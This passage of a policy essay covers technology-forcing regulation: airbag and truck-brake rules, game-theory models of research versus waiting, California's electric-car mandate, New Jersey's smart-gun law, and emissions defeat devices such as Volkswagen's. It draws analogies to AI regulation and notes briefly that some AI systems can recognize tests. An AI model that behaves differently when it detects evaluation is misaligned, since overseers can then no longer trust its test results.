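Airbags did not sell well either. General Motors told the government in 1970 that it planned to make passive protection standard on all its 1975 cars. It tested airbags in a fleet of 1,000 Chevrolets and ordered 100,000 sensor systems from the supplier Eaton. It offered airbags as an option on some models from 1974 to 1976 and sold about 10,000 cars with them. Lee and colleagues find this remarkably low, because choosing airbags let buyers avoid the hated interlock until Congress banned it. General Motors then dropped the option and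 joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule.

### Repeal and return

In December 1976 the Secretary of Transportation, William Coleman, suspended the passive restraint requirement. He found the devices technologically and economically feasible but expected the public to resist them. He proposed putting them in up to 500,000 cars first so that people could get used to them. His successor, Brock Adams, thought the trial unnecessary and issued a new rule within months. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

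Adams's rule was meant to protect people who don't fasten their seat belts. It let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts, which run from the door to the seat and wrap around people as they get in. NHTSA expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 carmakers planned to install automatic belts in about 99%. Most of the automatic belts had a buckle that let owners detach them and leave them detached. These belts still complied with the rule because NHTSA had agreed to the buckle at a manufacturer's request, after assurances that it would not make the belts less safe.

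The Reagan administration began reconsidering the rule in February 1981, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. NHTSA then repealed it, saying that it could no longer predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use and that such an uncertain benefit did not justify a cost of about $1 billion.

The insurance company State Farm and an association of other insurers sued. In 1983 all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that NHTSA had not adequately explained the repeal. If people would detach the belts, the obvious answer was to require airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective, but NHTSA did not discuss that option in its explanation. It also did not explain why it rejected automatic belts that people could loosen but not detach.

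Five justices went further and faulted NHTSA's reasoning about detachable belts. White wrote that a driver must fasten a manual belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again, so a forgetful driver would still be protected. The other four justices thought NHTSA had explained its doubts well enough. The Court ordered NHTSA to reconsider and give reasons, but did not order it to require airbags.

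In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the new Secretary of Transportation, issued another rule. A Justice Department brief describes a four-year phase-in starting in September 1986, with manufacturers again free to choose which device to install. The rule would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. In 1988 Chrysler, the named party in the 1972 case, became the first company to make airbags standard in all its American-made cars, and Ford began installing them in 1989. Airbags became compulsory only in the 1990s.

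### What the dummy did not measure

Airbags also killed people, including children. The bag has to inflate very fast, so it can badly injure someone too close. Engineers knew about this danger long before airbags were common, and carmakers raised it in the Chrysler case. According to the opinion, Eaton expected to solve the problem of a child standing near the dashboard "in the near future".

The early test used a dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall, so a car could pass without anyone measuring what its airbag would do to a child or a small adult. Peck's demand for repeatable results did not address this gap, because a test can be repeatable for one body size without covering others.

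NHTSA adopted a plan to reduce the risks from airbags in 1996, and a 1998 law required it to improve protection for people of different sizes while minimizing the danger to infants and children. According to NHTSA, the resulting rule added new injury limits and replaced the single test dummy with a family of dummies. To test protection for people without belts, it replaced a simulated crash on a sled with a real crash into a rigid barrier. Carmakers had to redesign airbags to protect the people the old test had left out.

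### Trucks with antilock brakes

NHTSA's brake standard for heavy vehicles, Standard 121, went wrong in a different way. Heavy trucks take much longer to stop than cars, and their wheels can lock when they brake hard. A locked wheel slides instead of rolling, so the driver may be unable to steer, or the trailer may swing around and fold against the cab (jackknifing).

In 1970 NHTSA proposed requiring trucks to stop from 60 miles per hour within 217 feet on a dry road, without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking any wheel "more than momentarily". The proposal did not mention a device, but most manufacturers said they would need antilock brakes, in which a small computer on each axle would sense when a wheel was about to lock and briefly release the brake. Manufacturers also needed much stronger front brakes to meet the shorter stopping distance.

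NHTSA repeatedly relaxed the required stopping distance, to 245 feet, then 258, 277 and eventually 293. It also postponed the starting date several times, but refused to delay again when trucks came under the rule in March 1975, citing millions of miles of antilock operation with few failures.

The antilock devices often failed once ordinary companies were using them. Ely (1978) collects the evidence in *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*. Consolidated Freightways, a haulage company, checked a sample of its new trailers and found that 65% of the devices were malfunctioning. General Motors checked its own vehicles and found 59% of the devices out of action. These samples were small, but a later survey by Consolidated Freightways found faults in 48% of its trailers. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning. Some warning lights stayed dark when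 the system was broken and others flashed constantly, so drivers or fleet managers disconnected them. Greyhound disconnected the antilock devices on its new buses as soon as they arrived.

A truck whose antilock system had failed could be more dangerous than an older truck, because it still had powerful front brakes but nothing to keep them from locking the wheels. The official test may have made this worse. Results varied with the road surface and with differences between mass-produced parts, so manufacturers made brakes stronger than the standard required to be sure of passing. NHTSA conceded that this could produce harsher brakes than the agency had wanted.

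Starting in January 1976, NHTSA suspended the rule for buses for a year. *Chaos in USA*, a February 1976 report in the trade magazine Commercial Motor, describes truck makers who had briefly built vehicles without antilock and no longer knew what they should be doing.

The truck maker Paccar, the American Trucking Associations and a group of equipment distributors challenged NHTSA's standard in the federal appeals court in San Francisco. Judge Walter Ely accepted that trucks needed better brakes and that the standard's goals were practicable. But he ruled that the standard had been "neither reasonable nor practicable" when it took effect. NHTSA's lawyers admitted that it had not checked any trucks for compliance in the first year. Its main evidence about reliability in use came from manufacturers and from its own tests of three tractor-trailers. The court struck down the 60-mile-per-hour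 stopping distance, which had made antilock necessary in practice, until NHTSA could show that trucks with the new brakes were reliable and safe on the road. Other parts of Standard 121 remained in force (Levin, 1978, *FMVSS Interpretation*).

### The second antilock rule

NHTSA collected that evidence between 1988 and 1993. The Federal Highway Administration's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Antilock Brake Systems* (1995) summarizes the study, which followed 200 trucks and 50 trailers with antilock brakes in ordinary commercial use and compared them with 88 trucks and 35 trailers without them. Recorders on the vehicles monitored the brakes, and researchers interviewed drivers and mechanics.

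Many vehicles arrived with antilock systems that didn't work properly, mostly because they had been installed incorrectly. Over two years and nearly 40 million miles, 63% of the trucks needed antilock maintenance from normal wear. But about three-quarters of the 421 incidents needed only an inspection or adjustment, and upkeep cost less than a twentieth of a cent per mile. When a system failed, the truck usually braked like one without antilock, because the system had not required stronger brakes.

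The researchers also returned to the companies after the trial. Thirteen were still maintaining the systems, and 97% of their test trucks had working antilock. At three companies that had stopped, the antilock no longer worked on two-thirds of the test trucks. If the law requires only that a device work on the day of sale, even a good one can become useless for lack of maintenance.

NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995) made antilock brakes compulsory on medium and heavy vehicles, after Congress ordered a rulemaking on truck brakes in 1991. It required a system that senses how the wheels are turning and adjusts the brakes, along with lamps to warn drivers of antilock failures. Trucks that pull trailers also had to pass a braking test on a slippery curve. The requirement applied to new trucks that pull trailers from March 1997, to trailers, buses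 and other air-braked trucks a year later, and to heavy vehicles with hydraulic brakes in 1999. The Federal Highway Administration also announced that it would propose requiring haulage companies to keep the systems working.

By 1995 antilock brakes were in everyday use in the United States and abroad, so that year's rule was technology-based, whereas the 1970s rule had tried to force an unproven device into mass production. The new rule lasted, although a petitioner later claimed that an NHTSA report linked antilock brakes on tractor-trailers to more fatal crashes. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, the agency reviewed the claim and refused to drop the requirement.

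### Why the results differed

Patent records suggest that the safety rules did make companies invent. Lee and colleagues counted 6,357 American patents on car safety from 1968 to 1998, about three times as many as on emission control, and the two rose and fell in much the same pattern. Safety patents also rose with the previous year's estimated cost of complying with safety rules. This relationship held for airbags but not for seat belts. Emission patents showed no such relationship over the whole period, which the researchers attribute to the 1980s, when emission limits hardly changed.

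This is only moderate evidence that the rules caused the inventions. The cost measure includes spending on airbags, which also rises when more customers want them. John Graham, whose history of airbags Lee and colleagues cite, argues that carmakers adopted them in the late 1980s mainly because buyers had become willing to pay for safety. Both accounts could be partly right, since the early rule may have prompted research that became profitable only later. In any case, safety rules were less effective at getting inventions into working cars than at getting companies to invent.

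Gerard and Lave attribute the resistance to the regulator's weaker credibility. Carmakers had to go back to Congress for any long delay in the emission limits, whereas NHTSA had set its own dates and could move them, so companies had more reason to keep arguing with it. This explanation fits airbags well, since three administrations changed the rule in five years, but it fits truck brakes poorly, since NHTSA held to its 1975 date and the new trucks had brakes that failed. Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave assume, without looking closely at the devices, that carmakers could have developed suitable ones in time. Congress was also not always steadier than NHTSA, since it postponed the emission limits twice and banned the interlock after about a year.

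Courts also had more to review under the safety law. Companies could challenge each standard as impracticable or its test as subjective. Under the emissions law, a carmaker could contest the EPA's refusal to grant a delay, but it couldn't ask a judge to throw out as infeasible the 90% cut that Congress had set. Even so, the courts in Chrysler and Paccar accepted the goals of the safety standards they reviewed, and in State Farm the Supreme Court ruled against the government's decision to rescind the passive restraint rule.

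Vehicle safety rules met more resistance partly because compliance was harder to measure. The EPA limited the weight of gas emitted per mile, which instruments can measure directly from the exhaust. For airbags, NHTSA first had to develop a crash-test dummy and then decide which readings meant a serious injury. For trucks, it specified the friction of the road using a tire that nobody made any more. But measurement doesn't explain why the seat-belt interlock rule failed, since anyone could check whether a car started with its belts unfastened.

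The interlock failed because people would not tolerate it, and the same problem explains detachable belts and disconnected warning lights. Public resistance is a weaker explanation for the delay of airbags, because drivers had to do nothing to use them day to day, whereas catalytic converters at least required them to buy unleaded petrol. General Motors' poor airbag sales show that few people would pay extra for the option, but few would have paid extra for a converter either. Coleman suspended the rule because he expected resistance, before most drivers had ever seen an airbag.

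Harm from immature devices best explains what happened to the trucks. When a converter fails, the car pollutes more but is still safe to drive. When the antilock system failed on a truck built to Standard 121, the truck could jackknife. Early airbags carried a similar risk for children. A regulator can require an imperfect converter and let engineers improve it over time, but requiring imperfect brakes endangers people from the first day. The EPA tried the converter in California first, whereas NHTSA applied Standard 121 to new trucks nationwide and did not begin its 200-truck trial until thirteen years later.

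## When does a firm invent, and when does it wait?

A firm that cannot yet meet a standard can pay for research, or wait and hope the government relents. When the deadline arrives, the government must decide whether to enforce the standard, because punishing a whole industry may hurt the public more than the missed standard does. Each side acts on a guess about what the other will do, so technology-forcing is partly a bargaining problem.

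### One firm and one regulator

Suppose research costs C and succeeds with probability s. If it succeeds, the firm spends K to build the invention into its products and comply. If the research fails or the firm never tries, it misses the deadline and faces a penalty L, which the government enforces with probability e. The penalty could be a fine, or the sales the firm loses when the government keeps its product off the market.

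A firm that waits expects to pay eL. A firm that does research pays C whatever happens, then K if it succeeds or an expected eL if it fails:

C + sK + (1 − s)eL

Research is the cheaper choice when this total is less than eL, which simplifies to:

C < s(eL − K)

The bracket is what the firm saves by complying instead of risking the penalty. It is multiplied by s because the firm saves that money only if the research works.

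For example, if research costs $200 million and has an even chance of success, compliance costs $300 million and the penalty is $2,000 million, the firm invests only if e, its estimate of the chance of enforcement, exceeds 0.35. When e is 0.5, waiting costs $1,000 million on average and investing costs $850 million. When e is 0.2, waiting costs $400 million and investing costs $550 million.

A firm that already had the invention would comply as soon as e passed 0.15, since 300 is 15% of 2,000. So if firms think a government is 25% likely to carry out its threat, the threat could get them to adopt a known device but not to look for a new one. A technology-forcing standard therefore needs more credible enforcement than a technology-based one.

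Enforcement has to be even more credible when the research is harder. If the chance of success is 0.25 rather than 0.5, e has to exceed 0.55 for research to pay. If the chance of success is below about 0.12, research doesn't pay even when enforcement is certain, and the firm would do better to spend its money on lobbying.

Doubling L halves the enforcement probability the government needs, but a very large penalty can still fail if firms doubt the government will impose it. A penalty of 10,000 with a 5% chance of enforcement costs the firm 500 on average, so it waits. A penalty of 2,000 with a 50% chance costs it 1,000, so it invests. The 1970 Clean Air Act's penalty was hard to believe, because few people thought the government would close General Motors.

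Courts have also been reluctant to order closures. McGarity recounts that in 1970 Oscar Boomer asked New York's highest court to shut a dirty, noisy cement plant next to his property. Boomer was confident that the company would find a way to clean up if the alternative was closing in eighteen months. The court didn't share his confidence and refused, although precedent fairly clearly favored him.

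### When enforcement depends on a rival

Regulators find it easier to punish a firm when another firm has shown that compliance is possible. In the 1970s, for example, the EPA banned the pesticides DDT, aldrin and dieldrin when it could point to substitutes, according to McGarity. When it moved on to heptachlor and chlordane, it exempted the uses for which it couldn't confidently predict a cheap substitute, including the use of chlordane against termites. McGarity thinks the termite exemption was probably a mistake, since thousands of people were later exposed to chlordane. The exemption also gave makers of termite poison little reason to look for a replacement.

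An example with two identical firms shows how this affects research. The firms have the same costs as before, and their research projects succeed or fail independently. If both fail, the government enforces the penalty with probability 0.1. If only one succeeds, the government enforces the penalty against the other with probability 0.9. The table gives one firm's expected cost in millions of dollars, assuming that a firm complies if its research succeeds.

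| | The rival waits | The rival does research |
|---|---|---|
| The firm waits | 200 | 1,000 |
| The firm does research | 450 | 850 |

If its rival waits, a firm that also waits has a 10% chance of paying the 2,000 penalty, for an average cost of 200. Research would cost it 200, plus an average of 150 for compliance and 100 for the penalty, or 450 in total. If the rival does research, the average chance of enforcement against a firm that fails to comply rises to 50%, because the rival has an even chance of success. Waiting then costs an average of 1,000, which is more than the 850 for research.

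Each firm should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. Waiting together and racing are both Nash equilibria, which means that neither firm can lower its costs by changing only its own choice. But the firms would much rather wait together, at a cost of 200 each, than race at 850 each. Given these numbers, a firm should start research only if it thinks there is more than a 62.5% chance that its rival is doing the same.

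Each firm may wait simply because it expects the others to, so slow progress like that of the American carmakers before 1970 doesn't prove a conspiracy. A firm that stumbled on a solution might even hide it, because complying would cost it 300, while keeping quiet would cost it only 200 on average if every other firm is waiting.

An outside inventor can get firms to stop waiting, as Honda and the catalyst suppliers helped to do with emission limits. In this example, waiting costs a firm more than research once an outsider has about a one-in-three chance of success. The government can also get firms to stop waiting by convincing them that there is at least a 40% chance it would enforce the rule even if everyone failed to meet it.

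A race between firms can also collapse if they expect the government to go easy on a laggard. Suppose the chance of enforcement after a rival's success is 0.5 instead of 0.9. The average chance of enforcement against a firm that waits then falls to 0.3, and research no longer pays. Judge Leventhal saw this danger in relaxing the emission limits late.

Easy copying also discourages research. If a waiting firm could copy its rival's invention for free and pay only the 300 to use it, waiting would cost 250 on average and research would cost 475. The public loses little if one firm invents and the others copy, but no firm invents if they all plan to copy.

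The model is illustrative, and its numbers are made up. It treats compliance as all or nothing on a single date, whereas real rules have interim limits and real firms partly succeed. It leaves out lobbying, any extra sales from a better product, and any fees from licensing the invention. It assumes both firms know the odds of success, which no real firm does. It also fixes the chance of enforcement in advance, whereas in practice a regulator decides what to do after seeing what the firms have achieved.

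### A regulator that can change its mind

Several economists have modeled that last problem. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao 1988) treats an industry as a single decision-maker facing a regulator that cannot commit to a standard in advance. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller 2006) reports that Yao shows the industry has a reason to invest too little if the regulator doesn't know how much the industry could invent. The regulator may then take poor results as evidence that the task is hard.

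Many environmental rules work only if firms make investments that they can't undo, so a firm that refuses to invest may force the government to drop the rule. In *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, Gersbach and Glazer compare this to a hold-up, in which one party exploits the fact that the other depends on it. They find that a tax on emissions may not solve the problem, since the government can abandon a tax as well. Tradable permits can, because they make possible an equilibrium in which every firm invests and the government goes ahead with the rule. This is probably because a firm that cleans up can sell permits to one that hasn't, so it gains from investing even if others hold back. The permits don't actually have to be traded, and few firms will want to buy them if every firm has invested.

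In Puller's own model, the regulator announces a standard, firms do research that lowers the cost of complying, the regulator sees the results and may revise the standard, and then the firms compete for customers. A firm's successful research encourages the regulator to tighten the standard, which raises the firm's own costs. Puller calls this the ratchet effect. But a tighter standard also raises rivals' costs, and it hurts them more if they have done less research.

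When a market has only one firm, nothing offsets the ratchet effect. In Puller's worked example, a monopolist does no research if the regulator can't commit, and regulation achieves 83% of the possible gain in social welfare. If the regulator can commit, the monopolist does some research and regulation achieves 98% of the gain. With two competing firms, commitment hardly matters, because regulation achieves 99% of the gain without it. If one firm held back, the other could do more research and leave it facing a tougher standard.

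The advantage of competition disappears when firms can copy each other. When 80% of what one firm learns passes to its rival, neither does any research. If one firm finds compliance somewhat harder than its rival does, the rival may do more research when the regulator can't commit, hoping to provoke a standard that drives the weaker firm out of the market. If the difference in compliance difficulty is very large, the regulator sets no standard.

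Puller warns that these results depend on the equations and numbers he chose. The firms in his model also know exactly what their research will yield and can meet any standard if they spend enough. Those assumptions fit refrigerators better than a technology that may turn out to be impossible, so the model probably understates how much an uncommitted regulator discourages the riskiest research.

But companies sometimes use regulation against their competitors. Puller reports that Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. An executive at its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool thought it could use government regulations "to their competitive advantage". The oil company Unocal went further in June 1991, when it showed California's regulators research on cheap ways to make petrol burn more cleanly without telling them that it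 had applied for a patent. That November they adopted a standard that Unocal had helped to shape and that overlapped with the patent. The standard made California's petrol cleaner, but in 1995 Unocal announced that it would collect royalties, and courts awarded it 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed.

### What makes a threat credible

Gerard and Lave's explanation of the airbag delays implies that firms take a deadline more seriously when the regulator can't move it. But their earlier study of the emission limits, *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005), suggests that limiting a regulator's options can also weaken it. According to a summary by Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), quoted in *Regulator credibility*, the study found that General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emission control while Chrysler may not have. Chrysler may have doubted that the EPA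 would enforce the Act because Congress had left the agency so few options.

A regulator that can't grant delays is harder to lobby, so it may be more likely to enforce the rule. But if its only other power is to stop a company from selling cars, it may be reluctant to enforce the rule at all. The best arrangement in the model combines a deadline that is hard to move with a penalty the government would be willing to impose, such as a fine that rises with each non-compliant product sold. The fines in AI bills would serve the same purpose.

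Chrysler's decision to do little research was risky but not reckless. A company can still comply if someone else sells it the device, as Chrysler did when it fitted catalytic converters to most of its 1975 cars.

Hart's review supports the emphasis on credibility. It finds that firms are more likely to innovate when they expect serious consequences for failing to comply and don't expect a legislature or court to spare them. Firms that opposed a regulation may also come to support it after they have invested in complying. Hart reports that American makers of cooling equipment planned to spend $5 billion over a decade on replacing hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. In 2018 an industry report called for a "firm timetable" for the restrictions, because a delay would have put that investment at risk. Competition encourages innovation up to a point. A monopolist has little reason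 to innovate, while firms in a highly competitive industry can't afford research that their competitors will soon imitate.

### California's electric-car mandate

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) ordered the largest carmakers to sell cars with no exhaust emissions. *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate* (Collantes, 2005) traces what followed. Zero-emission cars were to make up 2% of each company's new sales in the state from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. The rule was formally a performance standard, but only battery cars had a realistic chance of meeting it in time.

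Earlier that year, General Motors had shown the Impact, a two-seat electric prototype, and said it would sell the car by the mid-1990s. Collantes thinks this encouraged CARB to include the quotas, although federal pressure over California's dirty air also mattered. This is a good example of the ratchet effect, and other carmakers could have concluded that showing a regulator a promising prototype is risky.

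CARB reviewed the program every two years, which let it learn but also gave carmakers regular chances to argue that they couldn't comply. Before the 1996 review, an expert panel reported that batteries had improved but that carmakers didn't think the driving range would satisfy even 2% of buyers. CARB dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10% quota for 2003. In return, the carmakers agreed to put a limited number of electric cars on the road as a demonstration. Later revisions let them earn much of their credit with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. General Motors and DaimlerChrysler still challenged parts of the program in court.

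Collantes coded the testimony at four public hearings between 1990 and 2003 and statistically grouped speakers with similar views. The carmakers mostly moved from objecting to technology-forcing in principle to arguing that electric cars and their market weren't ready. By 2003, CARB's own staff were in the same group as most of the carmakers. The grouping is rough, since it placed General Motors among the supporters of technology-forcing in 2001, but it fits CARB's gradual loss of confidence in its own deadline.

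He found no evidence of significant coordination among the carmakers, and people in the industry and at CARB told him that the companies competed too fiercely to coordinate. He concludes that a regulator can exploit this competition. That may be too optimistic, because firms can all wait without coordinating.

The mandate produced few electric cars at first. General Motors built a little over 1,100 of the EV1, the production version of the Impact. It leased them to drivers, then took them back and crushed most of them. Collantes notes that some people consider the mandate a failure, while others credit it with starting a revolution in car technology. Puller also mentions an accusation by advocates of electric-car rules that carmakers suppressed fuel-cell technology to discourage regulation, but he offers no evidence for it.

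Electric cars did become common in California later, making up about a quarter of new sales by 2024, counting plug-in hybrids. The mandate helped by letting companies trade credits. Tesla, which made only electric cars, earned badly needed money in its early years by selling credits to carmakers that fell short of the requirement. But sales of laptops and phones had funded much of the improvement in batteries, and governments were subsidizing people who bought electric cars.

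In *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, Rozendaal and Vollebergh studied car companies' patents from 2000 to 2016 and found that fuel economy and greenhouse gas standards led to more invention in electric and hydrogen fuel-cell cars. Those standards tightened gradually and didn't require any company to sell an electric car, so the study offers little evidence about California's quotas. It does suggest that a sales mandate isn't the only way to get firms to work on a new technology. Carmakers also had to guess whether batteries or fuel cells would win, a problem that Dugoua and Dumas examine. A company can reasonably delay a large investment until the answer is clearer.

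California's current version of the mandate, adopted in 2022, required 35% of new cars to be zero-emission or plug-in hybrid in model year 2026, rising to 100% in 2035. The state needs a federal waiver to enforce its own vehicle standards, and in June 2025 President Trump signed a resolution of Congress cancelling the waiver for this rule. California and ten other states sued, arguing that Congress couldn't lawfully cancel a waiver that way. In 2026 Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* still described the administration as revoking the state's waivers.

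In 2018 Hart cited California as a place where firms had little hope of appealing to a higher authority, partly because the Clean Air Act gives the state a special status. In 2025 such an appeal succeeded. Companies that had built electric-car factories to meet the quotas then had to compete with companies that hadn't, the same unfairness Leventhal feared.

### New Jersey's smart-gun law

New Jersey's Childproof Handgun Law of 2002 concerned smart guns, which are meant to fire only for an authorized user. Nobody was selling one at the time, and the law set no deadline for doing so. About three years after a dealer anywhere in the United States first received a production model, New Jersey's dealers would be allowed to sell only smart guns to the public.

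An inventor stood to gain a captive market, but anyone who disliked the mandate could block it by keeping smart guns out of shops. This is like cutting the chance of enforcement to zero when both firms fail in the two-firm example. The firms then lose nothing if both wait, and a firm should start research only if it thinks its rival is at least about 78% likely to be doing so, up from 62.5%.

In 2014 the German company Armatix tried to sell the iP1, a small-calibre pistol that worked only near a special wristwatch. After a backlash, a California gun shop linked to the pistol denied having offered it. A Maryland dealer announced that he would sell it, but received death threats and changed his mind within about a day. Many of the protesters were worried that a sale in either state could start the countdown in New Jersey. Later that year New Jersey's attorney general decided that the iP1 didn't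 qualify as a smart gun, because anyone could fire it when it was within range of the watch.

The mandate was only part of the reason for the lack of smart guns. Many gun owners distrusted electronics in a weapon they might need in an emergency, and the technology was immature. But the law gave even people who didn't mind others buying smart guns a reason to keep them out of shops.

Like New Jersey's gun law, California's 1963 law on exhaust controls took effect only after someone had produced a working device. California's law sped the carmakers up because they couldn't block the trigger. State officials tested the devices, and independent suppliers were eager to submit them. New Jersey's trigger depended on a dealer's willingness to stock the gun, and a dealer is easy to boycott or threaten.

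A stop requirement for AI could have the same flaw if it took effect only after a company had shown that a reliable stop was feasible. Each developer would then have a reason not to be the first to show this, unless outside researchers could do so without the developers' cooperation.

In 2019 New Jersey replaced its mandate, with the support of Loretta Weinberg, a sponsor of the original law. Under the new law, dealers must stock at least one smart gun after a state commission approves a model, but they can still sell ordinary handguns. Gun owners who want ordinary handguns therefore have much less reason to keep the first smart gun off the market.

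## How do firms comply on paper only?

A firm that can't meet a standard may be able to cheat instead of doing research or waiting. It can tune its product to do well on the official test but worse elsewhere. It can build a product that detects the test and behaves differently until the test ends. Where the law requires a procedure instead of a measured result, the firm can write one down without showing that it works.

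In the earlier model of one firm and one regulator, a firm that waits and openly misses the deadline pays a penalty L with probability e. Suppose cheating itself costs nothing, and a firm that cheats is caught with probability d and pays the same penalty. Cheating then costs dL on average, so it is cheaper than waiting whenever d is smaller than e. If the government gets stricter about missed deadlines but doesn't improve its tests, some firms will switch from waiting to cheating. With the earlier figures, where research costs $850 million on average and the penalty is $2,000 million, cheating is the cheapest option unless the chance of detection exceeds 42.5%. Governments usually punish fraud more heavily than failure, which lowers that threshold.

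### Why a fixed test invites cheating

American regulators certify cars mainly through a laboratory test. The car's wheels turn on rollers, known as a dynamometer, while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds called a driving cycle. Using one cycle for every car makes the results repeatable, which is what the court in the Chrysler case wanted from the crash-test dummy. But engineers then know exactly which conditions are tested, and keeping the exhaust clean in other conditions does not improve a car's results.

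In 1995, General Motors agreed to a $45 million settlement over 500,000 Cadillacs that emitted more carbon monoxide when the climate control was on, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998). Testers ran the official emissions test with the climate control off.

A car can detect an emissions test because its wheels turn on rollers for many minutes while the steering wheel hardly moves, and its speed follows a published pattern. Some AI systems can also recognize tests, but from different clues.

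American law covers both tuning and detection, so a car can break the rules without recognizing a test. The Justice Department's plea agreement with IAV, an engineering company half-owned by Volkswagen, sets out these rules. A carmaker must describe and justify every design element that adjusts the emission controls in response to a condition such as speed or temperature. The EPA treats such an element as a defeat device if it weakens the controls in conditions that drivers can expect in normal use, with exceptions for purposes such as protecting the vehicle from damage.

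In July 2026 the High Court in England read the European rule more narrowly in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a claim that more than 1.6 million people had joined. Fountain Court's *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx Emissions litigation* (2026) reports that the judge, Sara Cockerill, held that a defeat device must detect the official test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better during it. She rejected the theory that a car's emissions should barely differ in and out of the test, according to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026). The claimants' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), say she found unlawful devices in three of the 20 sample vehicles and that much of Europe takes a broader view. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports that both sides are considering appeals.

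Engineers can follow the narrow definition more easily, since every engine runs differently in different conditions. But it does little to stop firms from tuning engines to the test, so regulators who adopt it need a test that covers more of ordinary driving.

### The truck engines of 1998

In October 1998 seven manufacturers, which together made 95% of the heavy-duty diesel engines sold in the United States, settled charges that they had installed defeat devices in about 1.3 million engines. The engines met the limits during the EPA's 20-minute test but emitted up to three times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the highway. The government estimated that they emitted 1.3 million excess tons in 1998 alone, or 6% of that year's nitrogen oxides from cars, trucks and industry.

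The test imitated stop-and-go city driving, but the engines switched to a fuel-saving mode at highway speeds, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Engine Manufacturers to Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines*. Adjusting a diesel engine to save fuel usually raises its nitrogen oxide emissions, and haulage companies care a great deal about fuel use. An EPA official quoted in Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA* (2015) said the software sensed things like timing, speed and temperature. Emissions stayed low while conditions resembled the test, but nitrogen oxides doubled or tripled otherwise.

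The diesel engine makers' software fell somewhere between tuning an engine to the test and detecting the test. Software that could detect a long highway run, which the test didn't include, didn't need to detect the test itself. Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test* reports that the manufacturers denied cheating and said the EPA had known about their designs. They settled, so no court decided who was right.

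The companies agreed to pay $83.4 million in civil penalties, or about $64 per engine. They also agreed to spend more than $850 million on cleaner engines, rebuilds, recalls and testing, and $109.5 million on other projects to reduce nitrogen oxides. They had to meet the 2004 emission limits by October 2002, 15 months early, and pass extra tests designed to reveal any new defeat devices.

### Volkswagen's software

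In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides would fully apply from model year 2007. Its supervisors realized they couldn't build a diesel that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers. They had engineers at Volkswagen and IAV write software to cheat the emissions test rather than abandon or delay the project.

Volkswagen's software recognized the published driving cycles used in emissions tests. During a test, it ran the emission controls fully and the car met the limit. On the road, it cut them back and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. A second group of cars, with larger engines, emitted up to nine times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen sold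 about 590,000 cars from the two groups in the United States, and millions of its diesels worldwide had cheating software.

Around 2012, parts in some Volkswagen cars began to fail. Engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which put more stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that the cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software detected a test. They also made it check the steering wheel angle to help detect tests. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars and told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

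Volkswagen's American penalties and settlements came to about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 per car. By comparison, the 1998 settlements had cost the engine makers about $800 per engine. Volkswagen's fines, refits and legal costs had passed €32 billion in total by 2024, according to Claims Journal (2024). A German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and employees and sentenced two of them to prison, DW reports.

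According to Fortune (2025), French prosecutors cite an expert report which concluded that Volkswagen's management had approved the cheating as a "cost-benefit" strategy. Volkswagen contests the accusations of aggravated fraud. If anyone did make that calculation, they badly underestimated either the chance of detection or the penalty. The 1998 settlements might have led them to expect a much smaller penalty.

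### How a road test exposed the gap

Researchers in Europe had found that diesel cars there emitted four to seven times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, therefore hired engineers at West Virginia University to test diesels under American conditions. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

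*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three vehicles. The researchers fitted each with a portable emissions measurement system, which samples the exhaust while someone drives. They drove five routes in California, including a highway, three city centres and a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. California's air regulator tested two of the vehicles on rollers, so the researchers could compare each vehicle's emissions in the laboratory and on the road.

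The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.04 grams per kilometre. Vehicles A and B were Volkswagens.

| Vehicle | Control for nitrogen oxides | Emissions on the road | Emissions in the official laboratory cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trap that stores nitrogen oxides and later breaks them down | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km |
| B | Catalyst that uses injected urea | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km |
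| C | Catalyst that uses injected urea | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

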